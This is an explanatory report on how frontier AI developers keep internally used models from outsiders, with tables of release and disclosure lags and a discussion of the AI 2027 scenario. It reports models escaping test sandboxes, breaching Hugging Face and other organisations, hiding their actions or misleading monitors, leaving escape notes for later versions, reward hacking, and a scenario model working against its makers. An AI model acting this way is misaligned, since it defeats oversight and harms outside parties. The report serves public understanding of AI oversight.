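# Secrecy about AI models used inside their developer: scenarios, law and evidence

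## What internal deployment is and who is left uninformed

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI model within the company. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any public release, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Some models are never released. While a model is used only internally, outsiders know little about it beyond what the developer chooses to tell them.

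Take an invented company. It finishes training a model in January and spends the rest of the month testing it. From February to the end of August its engineers use the model to write code, and its researchers use it to plan experiments for the next model. In September the company releases a weaker version, smaller and cheaper to run. The knowledge might spread like this:

| | January: testing | February to August: use inside | September: release |
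|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | Knows the scores and the failures | Sees daily what the model does well and where it misbehaves | Knows how far the public version falls short |
| Other staff | Hear that a new model exists | Use it, but have not seen the worst test results | Read the public version's scores with everyone else |
| Board | Hears a date and a budget | Hears that research is going faster | Approves the release |
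| Regulator | Knows nothing | Receives short summaries in April and July that rate the risk as low | Reads what the company publishes |
| Public | Knows nothing | Hears rumours | Takes the weaker version for the company's best |

The seven months between first use and release are the release lag. The disclosure lag is the time between an event and the day a given audience hears of it. If the model deletes part of a colleague's training data in March and the company mentions this in its July summary to the regulator, the disclosure lag for the regulator is four months. The public may never hear of it. Customers remain partly uninformed even after the September release, because the company keeps using a stronger version internally and they cannot tell that theirs is the weaker one.

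### From a file of numbers to a colleague

In January the company has a file containing the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model does better on text, code and practice tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In testing, staff or invited outsiders give the model set problems to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Use begins when people rely on the output, for instance when an engineer puts code the model wrote into the company's own software.

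Developers report a model's abilities, risks and safeguards in a system card, which they normally publish when they release the model to the public. In the hypothetical case, the card therefore comes out in September and describes the weaker version.

The two versions may also differ in how they respond to harmful requests. Before release, developers train a model to refuse such requests and put filters around it. Inside the company, researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which lack the refusals and comply with any request. One legitimate reason to keep such a version is that developers can't properly test what a model knows about viruses if it declines to answer. Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of its Mythos Preview model in a trial of this kind. Delaney and colleagues report that the trial measured how much the model helped people write virology protocols, compared with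 one group that had an older model and another that had none. A malicious employee with access to the same snapshot could use it to cause harm.

Privileged access is permission to use an internal model, possibly without the public version's safeguards. A company may give it to all its staff, a few teams or a handful of leaders. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that it can go deeper than any customer's access. An employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, imagine an employee who adds an instruction to always act in that employee's interest. The model itself may also be allowed to read and change the company's private code and start training runs, which no customer's chatbot is allowed to do.

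Those permissions make most sense for AI research automation, in which AI models design, train and test further AI models. Stix and colleagues describe a loop in which a model helps human researchers build a better model, which then takes over more of the research, with people doing and checking less at each turn. OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for a "true automated AI researcher". The full loop is still a forecast, and Pistillo (2025) judged complete automation of AI research not yet feasible in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary whose latest version dates from May 2026. But even partial automation supports Kwon and Casper's point that a developer's internal use of its models shapes which products everyone else gets and when, so people who will only ever use well-behaved public models still have a stake in it.

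### Two definitions and four awkward cases

Researchers disagree about which models the term "internal deployment" should cover. Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same wording. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) reject this definition and count any model that does "privileged tasks" inside its developer. These tasks are AI research and engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure. They include models that customers can also buy because the questions outsiders most need answered, such as how much autonomy the model has and what controls are in place, arise either way.

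If a developer shares a model with fifty partner firms, the model stops being internally deployed under the exclusive definition as soon as the first partner logs in, although the public still cannot use it. Stix and colleagues seem uneasy with this themselves, because their list of possible user groups for an internal system includes government partners and outside testers. Pistillo quotes a looser definition by Acharya and Delaney that allows for "a few external experts", but fifty firms are clearly more than that. Meta's own safety framework restricts internal deployment to Meta personnel. Charnock and colleagues would still count the model as internally deployed, provided it does privileged work inside the developer.

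There are recent examples of this case. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners, with no plan to sell it generally. In June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the US administration had approved, and described the arrangement as temporary (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). Partners in such schemes can learn a good deal about what a model does for them, but they do not see how the developer itself uses it.

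A developer may run an unguarded version of a public model internally. Whether the exclusive definition covers this case depends on whether the unguarded version counts as separate from the public one. Stix and colleagues write about AI "systems", which they take to include the prompts and databases around the weights as well as the weights. On that reading, the public weights with the filters off are a different system that only the developer can use, so the definition covers it. If "the model" means the weights alone, the definition does not cover it. Charnock and colleagues avoid the question by looking at the work done. Delaney and colleagues define internal use to include both unreleased models and public models that run internally with enhanced capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters.

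A model whose training never ends can meet both main definitions of internal deployment, since neither requires a finished product, but it is hard to say when its deployment began. In a system card that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic described giving staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Describing a company as one that "finishes a model in January" therefore somewhat simplifies what happens. Customers want stable versions, as Kwon and Casper observe, but a tool for colleagues can change continuously. The length of a release lag therefore depends on which version is chosen as the starting point. The six weeks between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement are counted from an early version. Delaney and colleagues suggest asking whether a system poses more risk than anything its developer has released,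 because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained by a method that makes unintended goals harder to rule out. They also want quarterly reports, to catch small changes that add up.

The remaining case is a model still under test. Read literally, the exclusive definition might include it, because testers have access. Kwon and Casper rule this out by separating deployment from development, when a tool is not yet operational. Charnock and colleagues list model evaluations among the privileged tasks, but a model being evaluated is not conducting an evaluation. A model under test may still harm outsiders. In 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

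Neither definition quite suits questions of secrecy. The exclusive one stops covering a model as soon as partners get access. The task-based one, less obviously, leaves out a secret model that advises executives on business strategy or analyses users' private data to keep them on a platform longer, because neither use is on the list of privileged tasks. Kwon and Casper name both as plausible internal uses, and anyone worried about the power of a few insiders would want to know about them. The simplest fix is to distinguish two terms. Internal deployment is putting a model to work inside its developer, on any task and whether or not others can use it too. An internal model is one deployed this way that the public cannot use. Under these definitions, Mythos Preview was an internal model in May 2026 even though partners had access. A public model that writes its developer's code is internally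 deployed but is not an internal model, though its counterpart without safeguards is one. Testing falls outside both terms, but outsiders may still need to hear about accidents that happen during it.

### What exactly is hidden

A developer can conceal that a model exists, what it can do, what it is used for, or what has gone wrong with it. In practice, a developer may conceal some of these facts and disclose others, so outsiders may know that a "secret model" exists.

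The existence of an internal model is sometimes the easiest fact about it for outsiders to guess. Stix and colleagues reason that Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build a single product of that name, presumably trains intermediate models that it will never sell. Outsiders cannot infer from this when the models were trained or what they can do.

Knowing what a model can do matters even to people who will never use it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short January 2025 essay from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, gives the example of image generators. An image generator without safeguards can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. People who know this can distrust pictures accordingly, but anyone with access to the generator can fool people who do not.

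A developer can disclose what a model can do without making clear how the model is used internally. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues quote the company's statement that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and they treat this as typical of what developers already declare. A reader cannot learn from the statement which parts of the training process involved the model, or who checked its work.

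Failures are probably the hardest for outsiders to learn about, because only the developer has the records and the failures embarrass it. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources for the claim that AI's power was growing faster than humans' ability to control it. According to IBTimes UK's account of Mills's Axios report, some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. These are serious claims, but they come from unnamed people, and an outsider cannot tell from them how often this happened or how bad it was.

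When a model is public, users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors take it apart, so outsiders get information that the developer does not control. They get no such information about an internal model. This creates information asymmetry, in which the developer knows facts about its models that those who should judge or check it do not. Kwon and Casper point out that the regulator's position is circular, because officials must already know that a system is worth asking about before they can demand the right records, and they could only have learned that through oversight.

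### Why a check at release comes too late

Safety policies at the large developers have relied heavily on testing a model before its public release. METR argues that this practice comes from ordinary products. Carmakers crash-test cars and toymakers check toys for choking hazards before selling them, which works because the danger falls mainly on the buyer. METR says that a powerful model, unlike a car still in the factory, can harm people outside the developer before its release, and it gives three ways this could happen.

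Someone may steal an internal model's weights. This risk begins as soon as the weights exist and continues after the company stops using the model, because the file is still worth stealing. Staff may misuse the model for their own ends while nobody outside the company knows they have it. The model may also pursue goals that its developer did not intend, sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers the company does not control. METR adds that this could happen even during training.

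In the invented case, a release test in late August would come after seven months of exposure to all of this. The test might also not cover the stronger model that staff have been using, because the company would naturally test the version it is about to sell, which is weaker and has its refusals in place.

Delaney and colleagues think that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder, so secrecy itself may not raise the risk of theft. METR concedes that hiding a model's existence gives a little protection. Its point about timing still holds, because a check in August cannot prevent a theft in March, however unlikely the theft was. METR calls release tests necessary but insufficient. It asks developers to forecast abilities before training, test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest, secure the weights, and monitor internal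 activity. It also asks them to disclose how they make these decisions, and calls for stronger whistleblower protection, so that the public has some assurance that the policies are real.

When METR published this, it had no incident to cite. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided an example of a model doing damage outside its developer before release. Others have also taken positions similar to METR's. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, calls for safeguards on risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as on public releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's behaviour before opening it to wide internal use. A day is short for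 a model of that strength, but the test came before wide internal use, in line with METR's call for earlier testing. Because the test was private, it did not meet METR's other demand, that people outside a developer should know what risks it is taking at the time.

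## What is known about real internal models and how it came out

Outsiders have learned about internal models from company announcements, a data leak, a hacked firm and anonymous sources. The dates in these accounts are more reliable than most of the claims. The dates show how long developers used models before the public could, and how long it took outsiders to learn that something had gone wrong.

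### How long models stay inside

OpenAI's GPT-4 is the usual historical example of internal use before release. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In the launch announcement, OpenAI said that it had spent six months making the model safer and more reliable, and that its staff were using GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. It did not say when they had started, so the usual figure of about six months of internal use is approximate. Some of that time went on testing.

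OpenAI held back one ability of Voice Engine, a model that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording, while already using the model in its products. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI dated the model to late 2022 and wrote that a small group of partners had been testing it since late 2023. It set no date for a general release because of the risk of impersonation. By then, customers had been hearing the model for months in ChatGPT's preset voices, but they could not use it to clone a voice.

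Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest timetable of any 2026 model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives 24 February as the start of internal use and 7 April as the date of the announcement. The public learned of the model by accident before then, when Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left descriptions of it, including a draft blog post that named it, in an unsecured data store that anyone could search. After Fortune contacted the company, Anthropic acknowledged the model and confirmed that some early-access customers were already trying it. Three days after Fortune's report, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

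Staff therefore knew in February, some customers and officials knew by late March, and everyone else found out through a security lapse. The leak came only twelve days before the official announcement, which Anthropic was probably already planning, since the leaked files included draft blog posts. The system card added details that the leak could not provide. It describes a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which Anthropic gives as its main reason for not releasing the model to the general public.

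According to a footnote in the card, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for catastrophic risks, did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic could perhaps have published much less, because it had never before written a system card for a model it was not putting on general sale.

The card also shows the limits of the 24-hour review before internal use. Anthropic wrote that it found some problems in its safety processes only after staff had been using the model. It had seen rare cases of its models taking clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer cases where they seemed to hide what they had done. Late in its evaluation, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

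Anthropic released its next model of this class in June in two forms, which its system card describes. Anyone can use Fable 5, but it blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and goes only to a few trusted partners. A single release date no longer describes such a model well, because most people still cannot use the abilities that made Anthropic cautious.

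In August Anthropic disclosed a model that it had no plan to release, which it called Model 2. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, generating data and longer tasks that it carried out by itself, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. That explanation is plausible, but a version that staff use heavily is also a working tool. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* also mentions a Model 1, which was roughly equal to the two Mythos models and which Anthropic did not expect to deploy widely even internally.

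OpenAI's best-documented unreleased model is one it designed to work by itself for very long periods. In May, the company announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the company used the model internally on a limited basis, paused that use after the model misbehaved, and resumed limited use several weeks before the post. It does not say when internal use began.

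Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By late November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*.

The table covers these models. An open lag is one that had not ended on the date given.

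| Model | Internal use | Access for outsiders | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | From the second half of 2022 | General release on 14 March 2023 | About six months |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Developed in late 2022 | A few partners from late 2023; others could only hear preset voices | Open after more than a year, in March 2024 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | From 24 February 2026 | Some customers by 26 March; announced on 7 April for selected partners | Six weeks to the announcement; no general release planned |
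| Long-running model (OpenAI) | By May 2026 | None for the public | Open after at least two months, on 20 July |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | By mid-July 2026 | None; no release planned | Open after about a month or more, on 14 August |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Internal tests by September 2026 | October release shelved | No release; start of use unknown |

GPT-4 is the only model here with a completed release lag. An average based only on released models would be too short, because it would leave out the models that stay internal longest. A long lag also isn't always the developer's choice. In June, for instance, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, as Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*.

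Even when the lag is short, the public may not have the developer's best model. OpenAI slowed the release of the first GPT-6 Astra over the summer because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It began releasing Astra on 3 September. Five days later it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's newest public model was therefore behind its internal one within a week of release, and probably from the first day.

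### How long outsiders waited to hear of accidents

A disclosure lag is the time a developer takes to notice what its model did, plus the time it then takes to tell someone. A long lag may come from poor monitoring or from a decision to keep quiet. Better logs help with poor monitoring, while a reporting deadline helps only once the developer knows there is something to report.

The table sets out five incidents from 2026. Dashes mark missing information.

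| Incident | Test or working use | Event | Developer knew | Authorities told | Public told | First to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model posts to GitHub | Test | By about 11 May | Soon afterwards | — | 20 July | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face break-in | Test | 11–13 July | 20 July | — | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Tests | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
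| Australian Medicare portal | — | 18 June | — | 10 September | — | — |
| Google's Gemini test | Test | May | — | — | September | The press |

OpenAI had set its long-running model a public challenge, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which competitors try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to report results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the challenge's rules call for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model took about an hour to get past the restrictions that were supposed to keep it off the internet. OpenAI wrote that earlier models had given up at this point. The model followed the challenge's rules and posted on GitHub, which OpenAI quickly noticed.

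The company soon closed the posting, but other competitors had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same challenge. Anyone following the speedrun could see the model's discovery, but OpenAI did not say until 20 July that the model had escaped its test environment to publish it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* puts the delay at ten weeks or more. If that is right, the escape had probably already happened when OpenAI announced the model's Erdős result in May. Transformer says that announcement did not mention any misbehaviour.

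OpenAI can fairly say it used the time well. It paused access and, before restoring it, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions, and gave users more control. The July post is also much more informative than a brief notice in May would have been. But OpenAI could have published both, and other developers with similar models might have used the weeks in between to check their own restrictions.

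The delay in the Hugging Face case had a different cause. OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, were responsible. The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, seven days after the attack ended, that its agents had probably done it. It told the public the next day.

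The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, both without their usual safeguards, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board of their own. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face for up to three days, and OpenAI did not realise it for a week. Transformer describes the motive as cheating, since Hugging Face held answers to the test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

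If Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in or had kept quiet about it, the public would have depended entirely on OpenAI to detect it. An outside victim is a useful source of information because it has its own records and reasons to speak, and doesn't need the developer's permission. When a model failure damages only the developer's own systems, there is no outside victim to report it.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, some of them as far back as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one internal model. Opus 4.7 was available to outsiders, so the case only partly concerns internal models. Anthropic disclosed the earliest breach between three and four months after it happened, but it is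 unclear how long Anthropic took to notice it.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. That rate means little until the company explains what counted as a run and how reviewers searched for incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked which models, dates and kinds of test the runs covered, and whether the company could now confirm that there had been no other incidents. It also asked whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand and how one of its models had tried to obtain money. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

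The public knows less about the other two cases. An incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took place on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident that had happened three to five months earlier, during a May test of its Gemini model. The dates don't show how serious either incident was. The Google case suggests that a developer may say nothing about an incident for months and then confirm it once a journalist has found out.

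These lags all occurred in a year when several AI transparency laws existed or were on their way. Transformer quotes a commentator who thought even the Hugging Face break-in would not be a reportable incident under the relevant US state laws.

### Failures in everyday work

At least four of the five incidents in the table happened in tests, so the dated incidents are better evidence about testing than about internal deployment. This may be partly because tests leave better records. They have a start and an end, and a model that breaks into somebody else's systems during one has obviously done something it wasn't allowed to do. A model that works alongside staff for months has permission to do many things, so a bad action may look like an ordinary one.

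There is some evidence of failures in everyday work, mostly undated. To check its new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of real internal sessions in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of these, the model explored computing resources it had no good reason to enter, and tried and failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it tried to stop every process within its reach, and failed only because the attempt timed out. OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions, so readers cannot work out how often such things happened. The company also concedes that the replay is imperfect, because a model does not always do the same thing twice.

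OpenAI reported no serious evasion of its safeguards after it restored access. That is encouraging, but the report comes from the same company that discovered the earlier failures only through use. One OpenAI employee, quoted by Transformer, praised the company for taking a "well loved" system away from its staff even though this slowed its own research. The remark suggests that the model had been doing useful work, which makes the pause more impressive but also means that future pauses will slow research too.

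Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model in internal use left notes, apparently addressed to later versions of itself, with instructions for escaping the company's restrictions. If accurate, this is among the more disturbing failures of the year, because one model's misbehaviour could carry over to the next. The report is hard to judge without the notes or the context in which the model wrote them.

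Anthropic's longest-running failure lasted eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors conversed with the company's models during that time without the filters against help with biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its Risk Report of 14 August, which covered the period up to 15 July. The 133 million figure counts every exchange made without the filters, most of them presumably harmless, so it does not measure harm. For secrecy, the duration matters more than the number of chats, because privileged access without the public safeguards had become routine for a large group of people and outsiders had no way to see it.

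Anthropic later disclosed milder cases. According to *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, the company reported in October that its models had exploited software weaknesses, submitted real forms on websites and found ways around limits on data and tools. Anthropic said that the impact was small and that the incidents did not involve customer data or its internal systems.

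Outside testers have found some failures themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 actions that Anthropic and OpenAI models took without authorisation during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create false identities online. Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most came from Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the same article, Anthropic and Meta had each reported models escaping from test environments in a similar way to OpenAI's. The problem therefore does not seem to be limited to one careless company. In an August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

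### The November claims about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios published the most sweeping claims so far about unreleased models. Mills based the article on more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew of debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. They also said that the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

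The sources blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries different approaches and receives a reward when it passes a test. A model trained this way may learn to get the reward by cheating, including by bypassing a safety restriction, and stronger models are better at cheating. Some sources thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was for the companies to keep their strongest models internal and release only products built with the models' help, which would make the release lag for those models permanent.

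An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". As an example, the spokesperson said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. In these replies, neither company disputed that the unreleased models are much stronger.

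Some of the article's claims are better supported than others. Both companies almost certainly have stronger models internally, since Anthropic has described Model 2 and OpenAI has credited unreleased models with mathematical proofs. The summer's incidents also make the claim about containment believable. The word "far" has the weakest support. In August Anthropic reported that Model 2 was a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. That is the most specific statement either company has made about the size of its own lead, and it describes a modest lead. But it covers only one company, up to the middle of July. The Axios sources were speaking four months later, which is long enough for a much stronger model to have appeared.

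The claim about employees' opinions is even harder to check. "Many" could mean a majority of researchers or a few dozen worried people in companies with thousands of staff, and people who think the models are safe have less reason to call a journalist. Axios also noted that the internal models had not yet surpassed humans in virtually every field, so even on the most alarming reading, the article describes powerful tools that are hard to control rather than a superhuman intelligence. Some politicians still reacted strongly. IBTimes UK quoted Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year, and Casar, who wanted the public to hear from the employees directly.

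The public models have since changed. Mowshowitz's Thanksgiving issue, published two days after the Axios article, already mentions the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Axios' sources may or may not have had this model in mind when they compared public and internal models. A week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many kinds of practical use, and he continued to rely mainly on Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but it suggests that "more powerful" should not be treated as a single quantity. For example, an internal model could be far ahead of a public one in mathematics but no better at routine office work.

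### Why nobody outside can measure the gap

Measuring the gap between internal and public models requires giving both the same tasks under the same conditions, and outsiders can test only the public models. For internal models, they can use the developer's published scores, where these exist, but the scores have become less informative even to the developer. Anthropic wrote in August that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When two models both get nearly everything right on a test, their scores cannot show which is better. Anthropic was already relying more on staff reports when it assessed Mythos Preview, and it described these as subjective and not necessarily reliable.

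Mathematics is a partial exception, because people can check a proof without access to the model that found it. Mills gives the example of a mathematician at Anthropic who proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open for more than 150 years. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Outsiders can infer from such a proof that the internal model can do at least this much with its user's help. They still don't know how much the mathematician contributed, how many attempts failed, or whether a public model could have done the same with as much computing time.

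Some outsiders see more than the public does. METR reviewed part of a Risk Report that Anthropic published in February, and received unpublished material to do so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI research, and details of a staff survey about the models. For its earlier review, METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. This access provides a real check on Anthropic's reasoning, but Anthropic chose what to hand over, and evidence about the models of February is of little use for assessing those of November. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has recently agreed to let some evaluators work inside the company, and they may eventually be better able to compare its models.

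The list of incidents has a similar weakness because it includes only those that have been revealed, which are probably not typical. Failures that reach another company's systems are more likely to become public than failures that stay inside the developer, and developers that publish long reports will look worse than those that publish little. Anthropic appears often in this record partly because it discloses a lot. If another developer has no reported incidents, its models may have behaved well, its staff may have missed failures, or it may not have disclosed them.

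Outsiders also cannot tell from the dates whether the problem is getting worse. The cluster of incidents between April and July could reflect more capable models, more testing, or companies that began to search their old records after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 runs, for instance, covered tests that had already taken place. If other developers carried out similar reviews, the number of known incidents from spring 2026 could still rise.

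## How scenarios describe a hidden lead

The internal models of 2026 were probably weeks or months ahead of what customers could use. Several writers have asked what would happen if that gap grew much larger while outsiders knew little about it. The most detailed answer is *AI 2027* (2025), a story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues that follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until its AI systems surpass humans at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI.

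*AI 2027* is useful because it spells out, month by month, what each group knows and why nobody steps in, though it is not evidence that these events will happen. Its authors wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The order of events matters more than the dates, because the authors consider everything after 2026 much harder to predict. Notes they later added to the web version explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median for one key step, an AI that codes better than the best engineers, by a year and a half.

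### Ten months of partial knowledge

The gap between OpenBrain's internal and public models opens in early 2026, when the company uses a model called Agent-1 to speed up its own research. Safety researchers have long considered automating AI research dangerous because progress inside a company could become too fast for people to follow. In the story, OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not informing the public. AI research is also what the models do best, so the public's understanding of them becomes increasingly outdated.

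The table shows who knows what in 2027.

| Month | Inside OpenBrain | US government | Public and other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 people know what Agent-2 can do | 50 officials know too | Chinese spies know; the public does not |
| February | Leaders present Agent-2 to officials | Security, defence and AI safety officials attend | China steals the weights |
| May | Some safety sympathisers lose their jobs or their access | The President has seen an early Agent-3 | Britain and the EU know little |
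| July | Staff keep the full Agent-3 | The President shields the company from new rules | The public gets the weaker Agent-3-mini |
| August | Algorithmic progress runs at 25 times its normal speed | A small group plans for an AI that escapes control | Close allies get limited access to Agent-3; China has heard of plans for Agent-4 |
| September | Safety researchers suspect Agent-4 of working against them | — | The public has not heard of Agent-4 |
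| October | A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo | Congress sends subpoenas; the White House sets up a committee | Newspaper readers learn of Agent-4 |

OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. Kokotajlo and colleagues put "responsibly" in inverted commas when describing this decision, because the company also wants to concentrate on its own research. A footnote adds that more training keeps improving Agent-2, so there is no obvious moment to turn it into a product, and that safety testing often delays a release by a few months anyway. An outsider could not tell these motives apart, since they all lead to the same decision.

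AI 2027 calls the restricted group the "silo". Of the 200 OpenBrain staff in it, 140 work on making the models more capable and only ten on alignment, the effort to give models the goals their developers intend. The others are executives, security staff and people who run the company's safety policies. The 50 officials all come from the executive branch, and the silo includes no members of Congress or judges.

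OpenBrain briefs the executive branch because it is practically the only body that could still stop the company, and it might find out anyway. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop it. The White House can also help the company by cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing down competitors. The briefing is therefore partly disclosure and partly lobbying. The officials who hear it care most about Agent-2's value for cyberwarfare.

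OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's AI safety institute before deployment, but the agreement counted only external deployment, so Britain doesn't get access to models the company uses only internally. The EU is also behind because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. The gap in the UK agreement may be the most realistic detail in the story, since it requires no conspiracy, only an agreement written with public products in mind.

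In the spring, a contract with the Defense Department requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Most employees get theirs quickly, but some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers do not. The company pushes the sympathisers out for fear that they might become whistleblowers. By then the models do so much of the work that losing these people does the company little harm. Automation thus weakens a protection for outsiders, because a company normally can't easily do without the employees who might object.

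In July, competitors release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved human-level AI and releasing Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper and weaker than Agent-3. Outside evaluators get one week with it before release and find that, with some retraining, it could help amateurs design a biological weapon. The public then knows roughly what kind of technology exists, but not how far ahead the internal version is. The October leak reveals a stronger model and evidence that it may be working against its makers.

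### How much a delay hides

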